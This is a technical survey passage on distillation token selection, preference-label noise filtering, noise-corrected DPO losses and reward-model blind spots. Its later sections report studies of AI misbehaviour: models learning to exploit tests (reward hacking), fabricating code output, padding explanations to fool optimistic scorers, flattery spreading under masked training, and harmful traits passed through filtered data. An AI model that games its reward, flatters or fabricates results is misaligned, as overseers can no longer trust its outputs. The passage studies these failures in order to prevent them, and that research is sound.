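$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

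Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. Unlike ordinary imitation, it therefore doesn't treat every token as good. There is also no overall label to overrule, since the teacher determines the direction of every update. Researchers in this field use "disagreement" to mean the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.

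A mask that keeps the tokens with the largest gaps selects the places where the student has most to change, but not necessarily those where it can learn most, because it gets direct feedback only on tokens it writes. If the student gives both "medicine" and "chemistry" a substantial probability, it will sometimes write each of them, and the teacher's scores can shift the balance. If the teacher gives a high probability to a word that the student almost never writes, the gap is large but the student rarely gets credit for choosing that word.

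Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, add this consideration to the score. Their measure of compatibility, $C_t$, is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's 16 most likely tokens. They multiply it by the size of the disagreement, $D_t$, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{teachability}_t = \tilde{D}_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

To test teachability as a measure, the researchers saved the beginnings of student responses and checked how much closer training brought the student's next-token predictions to the teacher's. Training on about 3% of tokens closed the gap by 0.047 when they selected tokens by teachability, 0.033 by disagreement alone and 0.021 at random. In another comparison, with equal numbers of tokens, teachability scored 0.130 and disagreement 0.120. Even disagreement over words the student was unlikely to choose scored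 0.105, while random tokens scored −0.130. Disagreement alone is therefore a rough guide, but still a useful one by this test.

Wang and colleagues then trained four student–teacher pairs on the 10% of tokens with the highest teachability. Compared with distillation on all tokens, the average score over six benchmarks rose by 2.5, 3.2 and 1.9 points for three pairs and stayed the same for the fourth. They also tried 5% on two pairs. The student scored higher than with distillation on all tokens when it learned from one teacher (57.4 against 53.7) and lower when it learned from the other (53.6 against 54.6). The reported spreads come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

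### Tokens that both models find unlikely

A ratio of probabilities also doesn't show how small the probabilities are. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is 2.3. The advantage is also 2.3 if the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, even though the token is then very unlikely under both models.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, kept the 10% of tokens with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Tokens that both models gave a probability of at most 1% made up 21% of this selection but half of its total advantage. Replacing them with the tokens with the next-largest advantages raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's accuracy on MATH-500 from 25.6% to 38.4%.

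Their method, DIAL-OPD, therefore takes the size of the probabilities into account. With $p$ for the student's probability and $q$ for the teacher's, the score is

$$s_t = \left|\log \frac{q}{p}\right|^{1-\beta} |q - p|^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the size of the advantage, and at $\beta = 1$ it is the difference in probability, which is 0.72 and 0.0009 for the two tokens above. Values of $\beta$ near 1 worked best. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. PowerOPD trains on every token but limits the size of the advantages.

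| Selection | 0.6B student, 20% kept | 0.6B student, 40% kept | 1.7B student, 20% kept | 1.7B student, 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.4% | 17.5% | 10.6% | 27.5% |
| Teachability | 2.7% | 4.1% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| DIAL-OPD, $\beta = 1$ | 19.9% | 24.7% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| *All tokens, ordinary distillation* | *19.4%* | *19.4%* | *32.1%* | *32.1%* |
| *All tokens, PowerOPD* | *23.8%* | *23.8%* | *34.1%* | *34.1%* |

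DIAL-OPD beats ordinary distillation with as few as 20% of the tokens. But PowerOPD, which drops no tokens, comes within about 1 point of DIAL-OPD's best result for each student. Most of the benefit seems to come from reducing the influence of extreme advantages, which doesn't require dropping tokens.

Zhao and colleagues also report that dropping tokens at random can help. When they kept a random 80% of tokens, the smaller student scored 38.4% on MATH-500, compared with 30.2% when it trained on all of them. They suggest that a small student cannot learn from so many noisy signals. However, their loss divides by the number of tokens kept, so the student still receives the same signals on average, as with the reweighted random masks described earlier. In the table, which covers more benchmarks, keeping a random 40% did worse than keeping everything.

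The poor results for teachability conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Teachability did worse than random selection in three of the four columns, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student did far worse with 40% of the tokens than with 20%. Both papers trained a student of that size with a 4-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, but they used different training problems and keep rates. Such low scores suggest that training broke down, perhaps because the method is unstable or because the second team implemented it differently.

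### When large disagreement is a good guide

Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, found that training on a few tokens where the teacher and student disagree strongly can be enough to match full distillation. They kept only the tokens to which the teacher gave at least 2.2 times the student's probability, less than 1.5% of all tokens, and gave each an advantage of +1. The student's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.0% to 64.5%, compared with 64.1% for full distillation. Training on the tokens with small disagreement, more than 90% of the total, worked much less well.

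The choice of teacher may explain the contrast with the teachability results. Judging by its name, this teacher was a version of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. Two models this closely related probably assign high probability to similar words, so most of their large disagreements would be over words the student already writes. With a less closely related teacher, more of the disagreement would involve other words.

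Neither compatibility nor disagreement shows that the teacher is right. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) adds a check for this to a method that combines GRPO with four specialist teachers. It scores answers to science questions against separate criteria, such as a correct calculation. If the student fails a criterion, the relevant teacher answers the same question, and it may teach only if its answer does better on that criterion. A teacher that passes then penalises the 10% of the student's tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability, along with their immediate neighbours.

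For a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the scientific reasoning average from 53.0% with GRPO alone to 55.0%, and the average for chemistry and medicine from 56.0% to 59.3%. Penalising random positions instead lowered the averages to 48.7% and 47.2%. That control exaggerates the value of good placement, because the teacher's signal in this method is never positive, so random placement also penalises good text. The more useful comparison is removing the check on the teachers, which lowered the scientific reasoning average to 50.6%, below the 53.0% reached with no teacher.

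## Removing whole examples on a model's judgement

Researchers can also use a model's judgement to decide whether to keep a whole example in training. For a preference pair, a reward model scores both responses. If it scores the rejected response higher, researchers can keep the pair, drop it, give it less weight or swap its labels.

Let $q$ again be the probability that a label is wrong. By the earlier calculation, keeping a pair is worth $1-2q$, so flipping it is worth $2q-1$. Dropping it is worth zero, so flipping is better than dropping once $q$ passes one half. But flipping is riskier when the scorer is wrong, because it trains the policy on an incorrect label instead of just removing a correct one.

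### Flipping the pairs that reward models reject

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different order. On about 25% of the pairs, the models' average score favoured the rejected response, even though all ten had trained on the opposite label.

To check these judgements, the researchers had GPT-4 label a validation set and sorted the pairs by the ensemble's score difference. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs that the ensemble rejected most strongly, 54% of the pairs with a score difference near zero, and 96% of the pairs where the ensemble supported the label most strongly. If GPT-4 was right, $q$ is about 0.84 for the most strongly rejected pairs, so flipping their labels makes sense. Near zero, $q$ is about 0.46, so flipping does slightly more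 harm than good. In one pair from that range, the replies to someone who wanted to take up running were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two lowest-scoring tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved accuracy. However, GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so a bias that GPT-4 shared with the ensemble would also have made flipping look beneficial. The ensemble's ten models aren't independent, and averaging their scores reduces errors that depend on training order but not errors that come from the data.

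In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested how flipping labels affects a policy. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and flipped the label of every pair that it ranked the other way, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO.

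| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped by the reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, the 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is well outside sampling error, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR is not. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, although the judge was again a language model. They did not test dropping the same pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reversing the labels and how much from no longer training on the original ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also swapped the labels of pairs its filter had discarded and added the pairs back to the training data.

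People can also relabel disputed pairs. In its main experiment, *RLTHF* trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then collected human labels mostly for pairs where the model's predictions conflicted with those labels or were uncertain. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the policy's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs and 49.2% with none. But the "human" labels came from the flipped dataset, so if the first reward model had wrongly reversed a human preference, the experiment treated the reversed label as correct.

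### A filter that ignores the label

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, planted errors in clean labels to see which ones a filter removes. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined the true preference in each pair. The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels in three ways:

- They flipped labels at random.
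- They made a flip more likely when the two responses had similar scores, as if annotators struggled with close calls.
- They added random noise to each score before comparing the responses, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

They trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the result with DPO. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still improved on its starting point with 45% of the labels wrong.

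The filter kept a pair if the reward model's confidence was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so the filter must have measured how far apart the reward model scored the two responses, not whether it agreed with the label. This explains why the filter failed against random flips. Every label was equally likely to be flipped, so the share of wrong labels was the same at every threshold. A filter that compared each label with the same reward model's preference would have removed every flip, because the correct labels came from that model.

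With the other two kinds of noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved the policy at every noise rate on both tasks, although it removed more than half of the pairs. The second kind flips labels more often when the two responses have similar true scores, so the threshold removes the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. If the true scores differ by $\Delta$, the chance of a flip is $\sigma(-|\Delta|/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets the noise level. On the summarisation task, $\gamma = 0.9$ made 20% of all labels wrong. At that noise level, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of 1.39, which gives an 18% chance of a flip, compared with 50% for two equally good responses. Pairs above the threshold have an even lower chance.

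A threshold of 0.99 made the policy worse in every setting, because too few pairs remained. The results at 0.8 are a best case, since Gao and colleagues took the confidence from the same reward model that defined the ground truth. An ordinary scorer would sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong judgement.

### Two reward models that select data for each other

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind co-teaching to reward models. In each batch, two reward models each pick the pairs that best fit their own ranking, and each trains on the other's selection. The method drops 20% to 30% of each batch. It also sorts the training data from easy to hard at the start of every epoch, so the two models progress at a similar rate.

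The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test in which the model must choose the better of two responses. The model in the last row was trained without a filter, using a loss corrected for label noise, which is explained below.

| Training | No planted flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
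|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model filters its own data | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| Sorted data, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Two models exchange selections, unsorted data | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Two models exchange selections, sorted data | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |
| Corrected loss (rDPO) | 73.98 | 69.18 | 62.81 |

Exchanging selections was about 6 points better than self-selection at every noise level. Self-selection was better than ordinary training but worse than sorting the data without a filter. These results support the earlier argument for a scorer whose mistakes differ from those of the model being trained.

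But removing planted flips doesn't explain most of the gain, because the full method beat ordinary training by 11.1 points even with no planted flips, compared with 9.9 points with 40%. Either it removed errors already present in HH-RLHF, or the sorting and joint training helped for other reasons. The sorted data alone accounted for about 7 points of the gain, and adding the exchange contributed another 3 to 4.

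Both models could also identify randomly flipped labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, 83% of the 40% of pairs that fit the first model worst were flips, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. Dropping those pairs would leave 11% of the remaining labels wrong with the first model and 15% with the ordinary one.

Training two 3-billion-parameter models with this exchange took 2.6 times the computation of training one, while training a single 7-billion-parameter model took 2.33 times. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.96, against 77.22 for two smaller models from the same family. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models gave only 68.79, so the benefit came from how the models trained together. But both models learned from the same dataset, and the planted errors were all random, so the experiment doesn't show whether two models would correct each other if both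 learned the same wrong preference from the dataset.

### Dropping disagreements in public datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* tested a disagreement filter on labels that nobody had deliberately corrupted. In four of the five public datasets it audited, an independent reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. The reward model agreed more often on the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because bugs are easier to recognise than better explanations.

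The researchers removed every pair on which the reward model disagreed and trained two policies with DPO on what was left. These are the average scores on 14 benchmarks:

| Dataset | Llama 8B, all pairs | Llama 8B, filtered | Qwen 7B, all pairs | Qwen 7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
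| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

The filter helped in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Most of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the gains can't be explained by a language-model judge sharing the filter's biases. The comparison doesn't include a control that removes a random fifth of the data, but random removal would be unlikely to help so consistently.

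The same filter did badly when the researchers used it alone to build a mixture of all five datasets. The Llama policy trained on that mixture averaged 51.74, below the 53.96 from unfiltered TuluDPO, and its score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 22.66 to 13.82. The comparison changes both the filter and the source data, so it does not contradict the gains within each dataset. But it shows that agreement with a reward model is not enough to make a good training set.

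A filter can also change which subjects the data covers. The researchers' first full recipe combined the reward model's ratings with ratings of prompt quality. Requests for information made up only 28.5% of the mixture, against at least 38% of TuluDPO. Both policies were worse at following instructions and writing code than when trained on TuluDPO. The researchers then restored about 20,000 pairs, chosen partly by subject, including some with prompts of only average quality. This raised the average score from 54.16 to 56.04 for Llama and from 60.48 to 62.05 for Qwen.

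### Correcting the loss instead of dropping pairs

If researchers can estimate how many labels are wrong, they can keep every pair and build the error rate into the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive such a loss for random flips. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the response marked preferred minus its score for the other. In DPO, this is $\beta[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$. The model's probability that the marked response is truly better is $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. If annotators flip a share $\eta$ of the labels, the probability of the recorded label is

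$$(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = (1-\eta)\,\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The new loss, called UDPO, is the negative logarithm of this probability, without the constant factor $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0$ it becomes ordinary DPO.

Two older corrections use the same assumption differently. cDPO treats every label as only partly certain, for example 80% likely to be right. rDPO subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels, so the average update equals the one clean labels would give. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards a label at an assumed noise rate of 20%.

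| Loss | Model strongly disagrees with label ($\Delta=-5$) | Model is undecided ($\Delta=0$) | Model strongly agrees ($\Delta=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| UDPO | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

UDPO keeps every pair in the dataset, but pairs that the policy confidently ranks against their label have almost no effect on training. This makes it a soft filter based on the policy's own judgement, and it can preserve a confident error just as a confidence-based mask can. rDPO avoids this problem because its updates are largest where the policy disagrees with the label. However, each wrong label then does more damage, and rDPO relies on correct labels elsewhere to cancel that damage.

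Wang and colleagues compared the losses on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 judged the trained model's answers against those the model gave before preference training. The table also includes Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that fit badly, and IPO, which changes DPO's loss without assuming any noise.

| Method | HH, no planted flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, no planted flips | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
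|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the better corrections recovered most of what DPO lost on HH. UDPO's lead over rDPO was small, and Dr.DPO did best on TL;DR at that noise level. Noise can't explain every gain over DPO, because IPO scored 14 points higher than DPO on TL;DR with no labels flipped. Some of these loss functions may help mainly by keeping the policy from moving too far.

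These tables include no filter, so they don't show whether correcting the loss is better than dropping pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared the two, and their exchange of selections beat rDPO on RewardBench even with unsorted data, by 1 point without planted flips and by 9 points with 40% planted flips. When they trained policies instead of reward models, their full method averaged a 76.3% win rate across three tasks and three noise levels, compared with 71.6% for rDPO. They did not test UDPO, which is newer.

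Wang and colleagues also prove that UDPO still reaches the right solution if the assumed noise rate is too high, which helps when nobody knows the true rate. But they assume that every pair has one correct answer. In the earlier case where annotators split 60 to 40 over long explanations, a loss with an assumed noise rate of 40% would treat the whole minority as noise and train the model to be certain that the majority is right.

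### Why errors that follow length or style are harder

Random errors tend to average out, so a model trained on randomly flipped labels can still learn the right preference, which makes the flipped pairs easier to spot. But errors that correlate with a feature such as length can outnumber the correct labels wherever that feature appears.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and in 30 of them the better response is much longer than the other. Flipping 20 labels at random leaves about 80% of the labels correct both in those 30 pairs and in the other 70. If all 20 flips fall on the 30 pairs, two thirds of their labels wrongly favour the shorter response. A scorer trained on this dataset may learn that shorter is better for such pairs. If it does, it disagrees with the 10 correct labels, and the filter drops them. The share of wrong labels in the whole dataset then rises from 20% to 22%, and no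 correct labels remain for pairs of that kind.

The noise-corrected losses have the same limit. UDPO can handle noise rates that vary between pairs, but only if every pair's rate is below one half. In this example, the rate is two thirds in the affected group.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested both kinds of error on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. One set of label flips was random, and the other depended on length, teaching the model to prefer shorter responses. Dr.DPO performed worse than plain DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%, probably because the model had learned the length rule, so the wrong labels fitted well and the correct ones looked like noise.

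Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO, gave the most accurate rankings under both random and structured errors. For each batch, it nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average gap between preferred and rejected responses, then gives less weight to the pairs whose gap shrinks most. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 20% random flips, GAPO scored 27.8% on a chat benchmark and Dr.DPO scored 27.4%, so random flips alone would hardly have distinguished the two. Cho and colleagues tested only one kind of structured error, and GAPO still relies on the model's own parameters to identify unreliable pairs.

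### Traits that survive filtering

A filter that makes no mistakes can still let through a trait that no single example displays. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every output that was not a plain list of numbers, then used the rest to train a student that started from the same model as the teacher. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

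The researchers also trained a teacher to behave harmfully and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This fits the explanation that the numbers carry small statistical traces of the teacher's parameters, which affect a student with nearly the same parameters. Nothing in the numbers themselves would lead a reward model to remove them, so knowing which model wrote the data is more useful here than a better filter.

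*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a trait that is easier to see in the text. The researchers asked a model to solve programming tasks with an instruction that encouraged it to exploit the tests. They removed every response that exploited the tests and trained the model on the remaining responses, without the instruction. After training, the model exploited tests more often than before. Many of the remaining responses included reasoning that considered the exploit before rejecting it, and the model learned from that reasoning too.

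Both experiments trained models by imitation, and neither used a reward model to filter preference pairs. They also set up the unwanted trait deliberately, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary data. In the programming experiment, the filter judged only whether the final solution was honest. A scorer that also rated the reasoning could have masked the passages about exploiting the tests. In the number experiment, no passage expressed the trait, so such a scorer would have had nothing to mask.

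## What the scorer's blind spots do over a training run

Suppose a flattering sentence such as "What a brilliant question!" appears in 100 responses during a training run. People reject 70 of these responses and prefer the other 30. The scorer stays fixed throughout the run and always rates the sentence good. Ordinary training pushes the sentence's probability up 30 times and down 70 times, a net of −40. A mask that drops disagreements between the scorer and people removes all 70 downward pushes and leaves +30. As in the earlier division example, the mask reverses the total without reversing any single update. Even if people rejected 99 of the 100 responses, the masked total would still be +1.

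The same thing can happen to good text. Suppose a correct but unusual proof technique appears in 100 responses, people prefer 70 of them, and the scorer always rates the technique as bad. Ordinary training pushes the technique up 70 times and down 30 times, for a total of +40. The mask removes the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, for a total of −30.

### Softer rules

Less drastic rules can prevent the reversal, depending on how highly the scorer rates the text. In the soft-weight rows below, each reward counts in proportion to the scorer's rating and each penalty in proportion to one minus the rating.

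| Rule | Flattering sentence | Unusual proof technique |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | −40 | +40 |
| Drop every disagreement | +30 | −30 |
| Drop a random half of the disagreements | −5 | +5 |
| Soft weights, ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 | +20 | −20 |
| Soft weights, ratings of 0.6 and 0.4 | −10 | +10 |
| Mask only rejected responses | +30 | +40 |
| Mask only preferred responses | −40 | −30 |

With soft weights, the total for the flattering sentence turns positive once the sentence's rating exceeds 0.7, the share of responses that people rejected. With random dropping, the total turns positive once the mask drops more than 57% of the disagreements. Masking only one kind of response protects against only one of the two mistakes.

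A hard mask does less damage if the scorer's errors are random. If the scorer rated the flattering sentence good in a random 60% of responses, the mask would keep 18 upward and 28 downward pushes, for a total of −10.

### What the policy could have written instead

These totals cover only the direct pushes on one sentence. The probabilities of all possible openings sum to 1, so a sentence can get a positive push and still become rarer if the alternatives get a larger one.

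Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact expression for this. Let $s$ be 1 if a response has some trait, such as flattery, and 0 otherwise. Let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Over the old policy's responses, $\omega$ averages 1, so the trait's frequency $T$ changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

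According to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, flattery spreads only if the responses that contain it gain more probability, on average, than the others. The equation uses the actual probabilities before and after the update, so it holds with or without a mask.

To apply this to the example, let $p$ be the share of responses with a given opening that people prefer, and $g$ the share in which the scorer rates that opening good. If the ratings and labels are otherwise unrelated, the average masked push on the opening is

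$$p\,g - (1-p)(1-g) = p + g - 1$$

The ordinary push is $2p - 1$. Under the mask, the scorer's approval therefore counts as much as people's approval.

Suppose the policy can open with either flattery or a plain sentence, and people prefer 70% of the responses with the plain one. If the scorer always rates the flattering sentence good, that sentence gets $0.3 + 1 - 1 = 0.3$. If the scorer rates plain openings good 90% of the time, plain openings get 0.6. Flattery still becomes rarer, but more slowly than without the mask, because the gap between the two openings is 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the scorer rates plain openings good less than 60% of the time, flattery spreads.

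Relative labels make a widespread fault harder to remove. One response in each preference pair always wins, so once both responses in every pair contain the flattery, half of all flattering responses get a good label, and ordinary training no longer discourages flattery on balance. The mask drops the penalties on the flattering sentence and keeps the rewards, so masked training continues to reinforce it even though the labels no longer depend on whether it is present.

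Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on ordinary GRPO, without a mask. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. They ran each setting three times. When the suggestion was right in 50% of the training questions, one of the three models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. At 75% and 90%, two of three did, and at 10% and 25%, none did. The equation's estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over the runs. But the equation requires the probabilities after each update, so it can explain past changes but can't forecast a run.

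### Reward hacking with a mask

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as the policy shifting probability towards outputs that score well but serve the intended goal less well. Early in training, high-scoring outputs are usually good. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score is less reliable.

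A mask gives the policy a weaker incentive to do this than a reward does, because the labels still affect what the policy learns. But where people prefer two kinds of text equally often, $p$ is the same for both, and which one becomes more common depends only on how the scorer rates them. The flattering sentence is then a case of reward hacking, even though the scorer's output is never used as a reward.

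Most controlled experiments on blind spots use the score as a reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added deliberate errors to an otherwise perfect checker of decimal sums. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in one common format also slowed training but hardly changed the result, because the models learned to use another format. The rejected format resembles the unusual proof technique, which suggests that losing the technique does little harm if the policy has an equally good alternative.

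Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", their accuracy fell to almost zero, because they wrote code they never ran and made up its output rather than just inserting the word.

Egashira and colleagues also found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start. An audit of the policy's early responses could miss such a blind spot because the text that triggers it is still rare.

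### Auditing a scorer against an exact answer

A more direct test of auditing needs a task where the true quality of every response is known. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model has to explain a decision by naming the features behind it. For each of the 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a second program, the exact oracle, lists every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. The oracle penalises explanations that leave out relevant features or add irrelevant ones.

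The researchers then degraded the oracle in seven ways to imitate common scorers. One version checked only whether the named features were sufficient to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra features. Another checked only that no relevant feature was missing. Others misread features at random, merged similar features, used an outdated version of the rules, or relied on a language model to read the explanation. The last checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision.

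Before training, the researchers tested each scorer on explanations of known quality. They measured its selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it rated explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each scorer's rating as the reward. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Two values in the last column come from two runs.

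| Scorer | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Merges similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Ignores extra features, checks for missing ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Ignores extra features, checks sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
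| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The two scorers that ignored extra features gave scores that were too high, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example from late in training, it named eight features when only three determined the decision. The sufficiency scorer's rating of the model on new cases reached 0.940, while the model's true score fell to 0.667.

The audit predicted the kind of failure well. It found that the language-model scorer was slightly pessimistic and mostly right about which explanation was better, and training with it did no measurable harm. The researchers had expected the model to exploit this scorer, which seemed too generous at the start of training. For the same selection error, optimistic scorers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, after adjusting for the share of steps that gave any training signal. The model can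 learn to repeat a fault that an optimistic scorer rewards, whereas a pessimistic scorer mostly wastes good examples.

The audit did not predict the size of the damage. The sufficiency scorer did 0.218 points of damage in the original experiment but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with different software, models and settings. The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, such as numerical precision and the number of parameters trained, and none accounted for it. In one model, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087 when the model started from a better level, so a model may need some skill before it can exploit a scorer.

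Selection error also doesn't show when a scorer stops giving information. The scorer that checked only the decision had by far the highest selection error, but it did less damage than the sufficiency scorer. Almost every explanation gave the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. Detecting this requires a short trial run.

Arunkumar and colleagues did not test a mask, which would mostly drop penalties if the scorer is optimistic and rewards if it is pessimistic. An audit should therefore record the direction of the scorer's errors as well as their number. It is unclear whether optimistic errors would again do more damage, because the masked push in the example is symmetric between the two kinds of error.

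### Giving less weight to fragile judgements

One repair is to trust the scorer less where a small change in it would reverse the update. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for whole responses with a method called SignCert-PO. In a typical reward model, the last layer turns a list of numbers $z_j$, which represents response $j$, into a score. The method calculates how far this layer's parameters would have to move before the response's advantage $A_j$ changed sign:

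$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert z_j - \bar{z} \rVert}, \qquad v_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the group's average and $v_j$ is the weight on the response's update. If $\Delta_j$ is ten times $\epsilon$, the response keeps 90% of its weight. If $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the weight is negative, so the method reverses the update, which a mask can't do. In one set of runs, $\epsilon$ was high enough to reverse 40% of the updates in each batch, although these were the ones whose direction was least certain.

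The small reward models were trained on labels from a larger model, which also judged the final policies. On general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy won 37.8% of comparisons before training, 26.9% after a standard variant of GRPO and 48.6% after SignCert-PO. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 21.0% with the GRPO variant and 60.0% with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO beat the GRPO variant in five of six settings and was 0.9 points behind in the other. It still needed a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and quality collapsed with both methods when that penalty was very small.

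SignCert-PO handles uncertain judgements better than consistent blind spots. A reward model that scores flattery very highly can give a flattering response a large advantage. This makes $\Delta_j$ large, so the method treats the judgement as reliable.

Ono and colleagues applied the method only to rewards. A version for masks could let the scorer overrule a label only if a small change to the scorer would not reverse its rating. This would restore some wrongly dropped labels, but probably not the 70 penalties on the flattering sentence.

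### Writing new penalties during training

Dynalize instead searches the policy's responses for faults as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a large language model reads 32 responses and their reward scores every five training steps. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the reward falls by 0.5 for each penalty that applies.

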